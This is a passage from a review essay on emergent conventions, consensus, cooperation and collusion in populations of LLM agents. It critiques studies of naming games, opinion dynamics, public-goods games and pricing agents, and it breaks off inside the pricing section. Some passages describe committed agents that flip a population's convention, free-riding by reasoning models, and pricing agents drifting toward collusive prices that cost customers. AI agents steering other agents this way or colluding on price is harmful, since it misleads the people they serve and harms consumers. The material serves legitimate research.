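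Outcomes are more predictable in larger populations. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 percent in the smallest population shown to 100 percent in the largest. In a small group, whichever word gets an early lead by luck quickly fills most agents' memories, but in a large group the luck averages out and the steady bias in the agents' responses determines the outcome. The population size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test with a few dozen agents may not show how a much larger deployment would behave.

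### Critical mass

Once a population agrees on a convention, it usually persists. To test how stable a convention is, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with populations in which every agent remembered only successful rounds with one letter. They then replaced some members with committed agents, which always give the other letter. The *critical mass* is the smallest share of committed agents that gets the rest of the population to switch to their letter.

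The share of dissenters needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent (1 agent in 48) to 67 percent (16 in 24), which is no longer a minority. In a 2018 experiment with human groups, on which Baronchelli also worked, the tipping point was about 25 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to that, at 5 agents in 24 for either letter. The 2 percent figure calls for some caution because it comes from three runs with Llama 3 in a different set-up, with 48 agents and memories of three rounds.

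Within a single model, the threshold depends on which letter is in place. Overturning M always takes at least as many committed agents as overturning Q. In Llama 3.1 populations, agents that all start with Q drift to M without any committed agents, so their agreement on Q is hardly a convention. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the thresholds for every pair among eight emotion words in four open-weight models. In populations of a distilled DeepSeek model, 3 percent committed agents could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 percent. Another pair was nearly balanced, at 21 and 29 percent, and for some pairs no number of committed agents was enough.

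In all of these populations, any agent could meet any other, a condition called well mixed. In real systems, some agents have many contacts and most have only a few. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents that made choices using stored probabilities from the same four models. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 16 percent when the committed agents were placed at random, 35 percent when they were the agents with the fewest contacts, and only 3 percent when they were those with the most. For most models, the critical mass was also lower on networks than in well-mixed populations. Consensus took up to twelve times as long on sparse networks, and in rare cases the population settled on a different convention. GPT-4o populations settled on "she" over "he" when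 well mixed, but "he" won most runs when each agent had only four fixed contacts.

An attacker who controls a few agents therefore needs to know both which convention to promote and where to place those agents. The 25 percent threshold found in human groups is a poor guide to the safety of a population of agents, where the threshold can be higher or lower.

### The data-leakage objection

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) dispute that the conventions emerged spontaneously. Their smaller objection is that the published code contains a rule from the classical naming game, which they argue makes repeating a successful word trivial. Under this rule, each player keeps a list of words and, after a match, deletes all but the matching one. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint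 Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the rule is a standard part of the game and explains only how one pair agrees. The hard part is how pairs that have agreed on different words come to share one. The group's later simulations are a stronger answer, because nearly all populations still converge when agents can choose either word in every memory state and nothing deletes their options.

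The main objection to these experiments is that the scientific literature on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so agents that converge may be reproducing a known result. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg argue that an outside observer cannot distinguish this knowledge from self-organization. Disguising the wording would not help because the game's structure would still be recognizable. They want to see a game that is absent from the training data, but concede that one is hard to devise.

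In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A model that treats the game as two-player may have learned that two players should stick with what works, but that rule is not enough to bring 24 agents to agreement. If all of them kept the choice from their first match for good, the population would stay divided.

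If agents always kept their letter after a match and always adopted their partner's letter after a miss, two agents that missed would trade letters. The number of agents holding each letter would never change, and the population would never converge. Llama 3.1 follows this rule almost exactly after its first round, so consensus has to come from the exceptions to the rule and from the way agents weigh longer histories. It is hard to see how a model could have learned either from a textbook account of coordination games.

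The objection applies to some findings more than others. It applies fully to the agents' habit of repeating successes and switching after failures, which the models can recite, and partly to convergence, which that habit helps produce. Leakage does not explain collective bias, because no publication reports that M beats Q, or that "her" wins in one model and "his" in another. These preferences must come from training, but as quirks of each model rather than as remembered results. On critical mass, agents following a script would have kept the established letter, according to the reply, so the success of committed minorities counts against leakage. That conclusion seems hasty, because an agent that repeatedly fails to match its partners has an obvious reason to switch, whatever its training data contained. The range of critical-mass sizes across models, from 2 to 67 percent, is better evidence,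 since models reproducing the literature should land near its figure of 25 percent.

The objection is most serious for researchers who want LLM agents to stand in for people. Barrie and Törnberg point out that people have the problem too, since economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do. Where the tendency to coordinate comes from matters less for predicting what populations of agents will do. Deployed agents have the same training as agents in an experiment, so if reading about coordination helps them agree in experiments, it will probably also help them agree in deployment.

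### Independent tests and newer models

The original study used models from 2023 and 2024, and the same researchers did most of the follow-up work. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, independently tested twelve small and medium-sized open-weight models, again with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five rounds. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions in most or all runs.

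At first, all of Bin Tareaf's agents saw the ten names in the same order, and they agreed quickly with little sign of negotiation. He then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Seven of the eight models he tested still converged in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth became slow and unreliable. Even with shuffled lists, agreement came at least twice as fast as in the classical naming game. Bin Tareaf attributes this speed to the fact that all copies of a model share preferences for certain names. Some, but not all, of the apparent negotiation between copies is therefore similarity that was there from the start.

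His results also depended heavily on the prompt. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90 percent of runs when a sentence described the agent's persona, but in none when a table gave the same description. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model in the original study, never formed a convention until he gave its agents a self-interested persona, and then it always did. His estimates of the critical mass for seven models are 20, 30 or 40 percent, compared with 21 to 25 percent in people. Each of his estimates is the smallest tested share that worked, so the true threshold may be lower. In two other models, even 40 percent was not enough.

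The populations described so far each consisted of copies of a single model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed different models in the same population and used more recent ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. Agents earn no points, and the prompt does not ask them to agree. In each round, the program draws a pair of agents. One says a meaningless five-letter label, and the other adds it to its memory, which holds 20 labels. A typical population has eight agents on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one, all from the same family. Agents on the same model start with the same label in every memory slot, and each model has a different label.

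In all seven families, the label of the strongest model won most often. With only two models and two labels, the stronger one won 67 percent of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81 percent for Claude 5 and 83 percent for Qwen 3.5. When three models of about the same size but from different families played together, none clearly dominated. Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with an equation from evolutionary game theory, in which x̄*ₖ* is the average probability that agents say label *k*, and *wₖ* measures how strongly the model that introduced it asserts itself:

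dx̄*ₖ*/d*τ* = x̄*ₖ* ( *wₖ* x̄*ₖ* − Σₗ *wₗ* x̄*ₗ*² )

A label spreads when its share, multiplied by *w*, is above the population's average. If all labels start with equal shares, the one with the highest *w* spreads most. In the Gemma 4 family, *w* is 3.44 for the largest model, 3.19 for the medium one and 2.52 for the smallest, and 78 percent of runs end on the largest model's label. The values of *w* come from the same runs they explain, so the fit describes the results more than it predicts them. The proposed mechanism is still plausible. A large model exaggerates the majority in its own memory, so it keeps using the same label even as it hears others, and the smaller models switch to its label.

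This experiment changes how the others should be interpreted, because the populations agree even without points, when knowing the best strategy in a coordination game is of no use. Language models continue patterns in their context, and when each agent's output becomes part of another's context, this alone can produce a common word without any goal of agreeing. None of these follow-ups repeats the scored game with the newest large models, so it remains unclear how much reasoning about a partner would add.

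Agreeing on a letter is much simpler than agreeing on a code with several signs. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two agents running on GPT-5.4 mini invent such a code. A sender sees four objects, such as a small red circle, and describes one of them with a short string of arbitrary symbols. A receiver has to guess which object it is. In the best condition, which gave each agent a private notebook and 25 possible messages, the receiver was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. The form of the memory made a large difference. In a version with 27 messages, agents with a fixed list of slots scored 53 percent late in the game, compared with 66 percent for agents with no notes, because outdated entries piled up and contradicted each other. The prompt told both agents to develop consistent signals, so the experiment does not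 show whether they would build a code unprompted.

### From letters to norms

A convention such as driving on the right is easy to keep because no driver gains by breaking it. A norm is harder to keep because individuals can gain by breaking it. For example, assistants that share a capped online service might have a norm of restraint, but each would gain by sending more requests. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that studies of LLM populations fall short on norms. Conventions arise easily, since even simple physical models produce order from local contact, but cooperation and punishment exist only among parties that could gain by acting against the group. In the naming game, an agent that breaks the convention only loses points, so the game cannot show whether agents would uphold a rule that goes against their own interests, or make others uphold it.

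Even when the labels are socially loaded, a population that settles on "gay" over "straight" has agreed only on which label to output for points, which is little evidence of how its members would treat anyone. The result does show that checking a single agent for bias can miss a preference that appears once agents interact. The naming game does not test whether the same happens in decisions with consequences, such as ranking job applicants.

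The game is more directly relevant to the arbitrary choices agents have to make when they work together, such as file names, message formats or the meaning of a status code. Agents benefit from matching each other on these choices, and the answer may not have been specified in advance. Flint and colleagues mention that the agents on OpenAI's message board in July 2026 developed such conventions within hours.

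Agreement on a letter is weak evidence that a population has become an agent. Each member tries to earn points for itself and does not know that a population exists, so the members have no common aim, and they have no different jobs to divide. An agent that deviates loses points, but no other agent objects or tries to correct it. The convention would probably survive the replacement of its members, although none of these studies tested that, because a newcomer that met only M would have a strong reason to adopt it after a single mismatch. A population can therefore have a stable collective habit, and even resist attempts to change it, without representing or wanting anything as a group.

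## Laboratory experiments on group opinion and consensus

In the naming game, agents meet one partner at a time and earn points for matching. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) instead showed each agent what everyone else currently preferred and gave no reward for agreeing. They wanted to know whether such a group would still reach agreement, and how large it could grow before agreement failed. They first posted the study in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in August 2026.

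### The majority-following rule

All the agents in a group are copies of one model. Half start with one opinion and half with the other, and the opinions are labelled only by the letters "k" and "z". At each step, a program draws one agent at random and shows it a list of its "friends", with every other agent's random name and current letter. The prompt asks which opinion the agent wants to support, without mentioning agreement or the majority. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own last choice, so it answers as if it had just joined the group. Because models slightly prefer some letters, the program keeps randomly swapping which letter stands for which opinion.

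With 50 agents and about ten updates per agent, groups of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved toward agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed.

Let *m* be the lead of one opinion over the other, as a share of the group. If 30 agents hold the first opinion and 20 the second, *m* is 0.2. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then approximately

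*P*(*m*) = ½ [ 1 + tanh(*βm*) ]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At *β* = 0 they toss a coin, and at very high values they always join the larger side. De Marzo told the journalist Esra Öz, for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), that every model they tested obeys this law. The 2025 version of the paper makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tends to go against small majorities.

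Suppose all 50 agents choose again after seeing the 30–20 split. At *β* = 1.5, each picks the leading opinion with probability 0.65, and the expected lead grows from 0.2 to tanh(0.3), or about 0.29. At *β* = 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, and the expected lead shrinks to about 0.10. A small lead *m* is expected to grow only when *β* is greater than 1, because tanh(*βm*) is close to *βm*. In the experiment, agents update one at a time, so the lead changes more gradually but in the same direction.

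A lead can stop growing before the group is unanimous. It levels off where *m* = tanh(*βm*), which for *β* = 1.5 is at *m* = 0.86. A group of 50 would then hover around 46 or 47 agents on one side, with three or four dissenters.

### Critical group size

Even in an almost unanimous group, each agent picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2*β*). A group of *N* agents then has about *N*e^(−2*β*) dissenters at any moment, which falls to one at a threshold of *β* = ½ ln *N*. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. Above the threshold, the last dissenters soon switch by chance, and the time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Below it, unanimity requires a rare coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with *N*. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

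Larger groups thus need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force weakens as the list gets longer. The *critical group size* is the size at which the falling force meets the rising threshold. It is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In one demonstration, De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and divided any group that failed to become unanimous in time. They kept dividing groups until the remaining ones were small enough to become unanimous, as one group of 25 did.

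The critical size rises steeply with a model's score on general knowledge tests. The more capable models apparently differ in how they respond to a majority, not in how well they detect one. When De Marzo and colleagues asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 percent, although GPT-4 Turbo is far more inclined to follow a majority. With only ten models from three companies, it is hard to separate the effect of capability from that of other differences in training.

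The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Two of five wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different response curve, and one affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet less strongly. When the opinions were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels could not cancel the preference, and the rule no longer fit. The critical size of 80 for GPT-4o therefore applies to choices between meaningless options, which are rare in real decisions, and is not a fixed property of the model.

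The comparison with human groups is the weakest part of the study. No people played the game, and the human figure is Dunbar's number, an estimate, usually 150 to 300, of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. The agents have no relationships to maintain, and they receive a complete, accurate list of everyone's choices. People with the same list could probably follow the majority in a group of a thousand too. Öz also urges caution about the comparison and quotes De Marzo saying that the results do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

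### Groups that exchange arguments

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran over 10,000 communities, nearly all with 32 agents on one of four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each community considered one question with two possible answers. Some questions were competition mathematics problems, and each agent also saw a worked solution to a different problem as its "expertise". The others were political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", and each agent answered on behalf of a person described in its prompt.

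The agents form a network and receive messages only from their neighbors. In each of eight rounds, an agent reads its neighbors' latest two-sentence messages, grouped into those from sources it "tends to agree with" and those from sources it "tends to disagree with". It then answers the question five times without showing any working, and the average of its answers, between −1 and 1, is its opinion for that round.

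A community's net opinion is the average of its agents' opinions, and its conviction is the average of their squares. A community is in *indifference* when conviction is low, in *polarization* when conviction is high but the two camps cancel out, and in *consensus* when most agents hold the same strong opinion. Conviction rose over time for every model on both kinds of question, and consensus became steadily more common. The number of communities in each category means little, though, because El and colleagues set the cut-offs separately for each model and question type to make the three categories about equally large. For Gemma on mathematics, consensus requires a net opinion above 0.994, so a community with 99 percent of its votes on one side could still count as polarized.

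The rule that El and colleagues fit to these communities extends De Marzo's. In a simplified notation, the probability that an agent's next opinion is positive is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*)), with *h* = *a* Σ *s*(friendly) + *b* Σ *s*(unfriendly) + *g*

Each *s* is a neighbor's current side, +1 or −1, and *g* is the agent's own leaning on the question. The S-curve is the same, since ½(1 + tanh *x*) equals 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)). The network and the personal leaning are new.

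The weight *a* on friendly neighbors lies between 0.99 and 3.03. The weight *b* on unfriendly neighbors is positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, close to zero in one, and clearly negative only for GPT-4o-mini on political statements. In most cases, then, agents move toward even unfriendly neighbors, which makes it hard for two camps to stay apart. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models. Strongly opinionated agents facing a hostile neighbor either moved toward it or stayed put, and communities with opposing views remained apart only when the prompt gave their members a confirmation bias.

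### Accuracy and political drift

Discussion made the majority answer more accurate on mathematics. In all four models, communities switched from a wrong majority to the right one more often than the reverse, and the improvement was strong in every model except Llama. The first majority already pools 160 answers, five from each agent, so the gain does not come just from counting more votes. In the fitted rule, a neighbor with the correct answer has more influence than one with the wrong answer (1.15 against 0.84 among Llama's friendly neighbors, before adding a term common to both). Perhaps it is easier to give a convincing reason for a correct answer, even in two sentences.

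The gain may not carry over to ordinary use. Agents had to give a gut answer, so reading a few reasons may have replaced some of the thinking they would normally do themselves. El and colleagues also kept only the questions on which answers varied most, which excludes cases where all copies confidently make the same mistake and discussion can do little to help.

Political statements have no correct answer, but communities of three of the four models still drifted to the right. The share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75 to 96 percent for Gemma, from 52 to 67 percent for Qwen and from 30 to 37 percent for GPT-4o-mini, while it stayed near 53 percent for Llama. GPT-4o-mini's communities began well to the left and still moved right, so a model's initial leaning does not determine the direction of the drift. The analysis covers only 12 statements. El and colleagues balanced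 them so that agreement was right-leaning for six and left-leaning for six, but a different set might give another result.

On mathematics, Llama's answers drifted toward one of the two labels. The share with the other label fell from 39 to 16 percent, although each label was correct equally often. This resembles the collective bias toward "M" in the naming game, and it may help explain why discussion improved Llama's accuracy less.

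### How well the rule predicts new groups

Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that predicts no change is usually right. El and colleagues therefore give equal weight to changes and non-changes, and to both answers, so that always predicting "no change" scores 50 percent. On questions not used for the fit, their rule scores 75 to 86 percent one round ahead. The score falls to 61 to 77 percent when the rule predicts all eight rounds from the initial opinions. The rule also works on kinds of network that were not used for the fit. After refitting, it scores 80 to 82 percent one round ahead for a group of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the approach is not limited to small models.

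Over a full run, the details of the network sometimes add very little. On mathematics, a simpler rule that uses only the community's average opinion and each agent's leaning scores 68.3 percent for Gemma and 60.5 percent for Llama on unseen random networks. The full rule scores 68.4 and 60.8 percent.

Chance also limits how well the rule can predict outcomes. El and colleagues ran each community four times with the same agents, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. The rule is therefore better at predicting how common each outcome will be, with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points, than at predicting what a particular community will do.

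### Mixed groups of humans and agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (September 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues put people and AI agents in the same groups. Each group had 24 members, who played 40 rounds with random partners. In every round, each partner wrote one English sentence describing the same abstract figure, then both saw the other's sentence and a similarity score. The people were students at Chinese universities, who earned more money the more similar the sentences were. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images.

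| Agents | Humans | Average similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

Groups seemed to agree more when they included a few agents, and less when a third or half of their members were agents. Agreement was high again with 18 agents. In every group with at least eight agents, the humans moved further toward the agents' initial descriptions than the agents moved toward the humans'. The group with three agents settled on likenesses such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares.

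Chen and colleagues' explanation is that copies of one model start with similar descriptions and change them less than people do, which gives others a stable target to move toward. In a version with eight agents on a smaller model, whose descriptions varied more from round to round, agreement was 0.725 instead of 0.534, which supports this explanation.

The participant numbers imply one group per condition, so a difference between conditions could come from the particular groups instead. The significance tests treat members as independent, although they had been influencing one another for 40 rounds. The drop at eight agents is better supported than the recovery at 18, because two further groups with eight agents, one prompted to be more imitative and the other more stubborn, did not do significantly better. In the group with 18 agents, 153 of the 276 pairs consist of two agents, and the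 agents already wrote alike before the game began, so some of the measured consensus is this initial similarity.

The human participants reported less agreement with the final description in the group with 18 agents than in the group with three. In groups with fewer agents, they were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI. The group with 18 agents showed the opposite pattern, but it included only six people. Participants earned money for giving similar descriptions, so they had good reason to use the majority's words whether or not they liked them.

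### Why convergence is not an aim

Almost any population whose members copy the majority with some randomness will follow a similar curve, so it is not very surprising that one equation fits so many groups. De Marzo's rule is also the standard description of a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest while heat disturbs it. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews about half a century of work that applies such models to people. The fit measures how strongly the members respond to one another, but it does not explain why. People may conform because they want to belong or think others know better, while language models may do so simply because they continue patterns in their context.

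El and colleagues derive their rule from an "energy" that is lowest when agents agree with their friendly neighbors and with their own leanings. A community can move toward lower energy without pursuing a goal, as a cooling magnet does.

A group with an aim should behave in ways that the majority-following rule does not predict. If an experimenter switched most members of a group that had settled on "k" to "z", the rest should switch too under the rule, but a group that wanted "k" would try to go back. A group might instead want agreement on any letter, in which case it should look for another way to agree when it fails to reach consensus. Groups above their critical size keep fluctuating instead. This is only weak evidence against an aim, because agents that have no memory and can reply only with a letter have little opportunity to try anything else.

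De Marzo told Öz that a population of individually well-behaved agents could settle into a harmful state and stay there through conformity alone. The majority-following rule makes this plausible, but the agents chose only between "k" and "z", so the experiment does not show whether they would follow a majority into something each would refuse to do alone. If they did, hiding the other agents' choices would remove the pressure to conform.

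## Laboratory experiments on cooperation, free-riding and price collusion

In the groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied, an agent lost nothing by holding out against the majority. It would gain by holding out in a social dilemma, where the choice that is best for each member leaves the whole group worse off. Economists have long studied such dilemmas by having people play games for small sums, and researchers now give the same games to LLM agents. Unlike the naming game, these games can show whether agents keep to a rule that lowers their own payoff. They also show sellers cooperating to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

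### One round of a public-goods game

Seven players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all seven, regardless of who contributed. If *e* is the endowment, *cᵢ* what player *i* contributes, *α* the multiplier and *N* the number of players, player *i* ends the round with

*πᵢ* = (*e* − *cᵢ*) + *α* Σⱼ *cⱼ* / *N*

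If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 140 tokens grows to 224 and each player receives 32. If one player keeps its 20 tokens, the pool grows from 120 to 192 and each player receives 27.4. The player who kept its tokens ends with 47.4.

| | Each contributor gets | Each player who keeps everything gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute | 32 | – | 224 |
| Six contribute | 27.4 | 47.4 | 212 |
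| One contributes | 4.6 | 24.6 | 152 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 140 |

Each contributed token adds 1.6 tokens to the group's total but returns only 0.23 (1.6 divided by 7) to the player who contributed it. Each player therefore ends up with more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do. But if all seven keep everything, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have if everyone contributed everything. Taking a share of the pool without contributing is called free-riding.

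### Reasoning models in the public-goods game

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents running on the same model play this game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent chooses between two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members get 20 more tokens, which they can spend on rewarding or punishing each other after seeing the contributions. A reward costs one token and gives the recipient one, while a punishment costs one and takes three from the recipient. The other group has no rewards or punishments.

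Agents see their own last five rounds and what everyone chose and earned, but the players' labels change every round, so they cannot follow anyone from one round to the next. They cannot send messages, and the prompt does not suggest a goal. The human comparison group played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
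|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0 by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other four models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself lead to cooperation and may even harm it. The explanations from o1-mini fit this view. One was that contributing nothing would maximize the model's own payoff because the group it had joined could not punish anyone.

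The evidence that reasoning causes free-riding is weaker than the paper's title implies. If reasoning were the cause, o3-mini should contribute less the longer it reasons, but its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as its effort setting increased. The highest setting and o1-preview each had only one run. At medium effort, o3-mini did not free-ride and typically contributed a fixed 10 tokens. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of OpenAI's training.

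Results from newer models cast doubt on a general link between reasoning and free-riding. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The main cooperation figures come from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 percent for people in one-shot versions of the game. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

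The trends also ran in opposite directions for OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, though it was 48.4 percent for the larger GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The finding in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that some models free-ride heavily and others hardly at all has held up, but how well a model reasons does not predict which it will do. Cooperation is also easier in a two-player game than in a group of seven, because a player can respond to a defector by defecting too, whereas withholding tokens from a common pool hurts everyone who contributed.

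### A shared lake

In the public-goods game, players build up a common resource. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse problem in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents draw on a resource that already exists. In one scenario they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock does not recover. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

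A full lake can supply 50 tons a month forever, or 10 per agent, so each agent can collect 120 tons over the 12 months of a run. If the agents empty it in the first month, they average 20 tons each. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back if it thinks ahead and expects the others to hold back too. If four agents took 10 tons each and the fifth took the remaining 60, the fifth would end the year with 60 tons instead of 120.

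GPT-4o groups sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and GPT-4 in 7 percent. Eight other models in the main comparison never did, and several always used up the resource in the first month.

Poor foresight seems to explain these failures better than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked single agents how much to harvest, no model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30 percent of the time, and the models that did best on this question also sustained the resource longest. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a given amount lengthened survival by four months on average. The collapses are hardly emergent, because agents that choose to take too much when asked alone also do so in groups. The successes are more interesting,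 because groups of the best models did better than their members' private answers would suggest.

Conversation accounts for part of this. In the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22 percent when Piatti and colleagues removed only the discussions. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level.

The agreements were only moderately robust. In a further test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to agree on how to share before a fifth joined that was instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one of the successful runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less after it took a large catch in its first month.

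*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) later tested a similar resource under different rules, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Four agents with equal powers kept the resource near its maximum, but it collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power than others. Whether a group sustains a commons therefore seems to depend on the rules as well as on the model.

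### Handing strategies on in the donor game

GovSim agents meet the same partners every month, whereas *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests whether agents will help strangers they will never meet again. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. In each pair, the donor can give up any part of its units, and the other agent receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles. The average agent would finish with 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody ever gave.

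A generous agent can benefit only through its reputation. Before deciding how much to give, the donor sees what the recipient last gave and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. The partners' histories matter because an agent that gave little may have been stingy or may have been refusing to help a stingy partner.

Vallinder and Hughes ran a game over ten generations of agents, with five runs for each of three models. After each game, the half of the agents with the most units survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the next game. Agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over the generations in three of the five runs. Generosity declined in all five GPT-4o runs, and it rose and crashed without a reliable trend in the Gemini 1.5 Flash runs.

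Small initial differences may have determined the outcomes of the Claude runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of their units in the three runs that succeeded, and 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial giving below which agents end up refusing to give to one another, though five runs are too few to locate one.

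In another version, donors could also give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude populations ended up richer, although their agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and ended up poorer. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, and this threat may explain Claude's gain, since actual punishments were almost certainly too rare to do so.

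It is less clear that selection drove the increase in generosity. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. If each model consistently shifts strategies in one direction when it rewrites advice, the trend could appear even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats the objection and includes a control condition in which strategies are passed on without selection. The donor-game study has no such control, so it is good evidence of large differences between the three models, but not of why they differ.

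### How pricing agents come to charge too much

Vallinder and Hughes end by warning that cooperation is not always desirable, and give price-fixing as an example. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested for price-fixing. Two agents, one for each of two competing sellers, set prices over 300 periods. Each agent sees both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous period. Each is instructed to maximize its user's long-run profit. The instructions do not mention cooperation, the agents cannot exchange messages, and neither is told that the other seller is using a language model.

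Each unit costs 1 to produce. If the sellers charge *p₁* and *p₂*, the first one sells

*q₁* = 100 · e^((2 − *p₁*)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − *p₁*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p₂*)/0.25) + 1 ]

units, where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium), at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price for a single period, is 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The last row of the table applies the formula to a seller that undercuts the monopoly price.

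| Prices | Units sold in total | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 94 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 73 | 34 |
| One charges 1.60, the other 1.92 | 86 | 41 and 17 |

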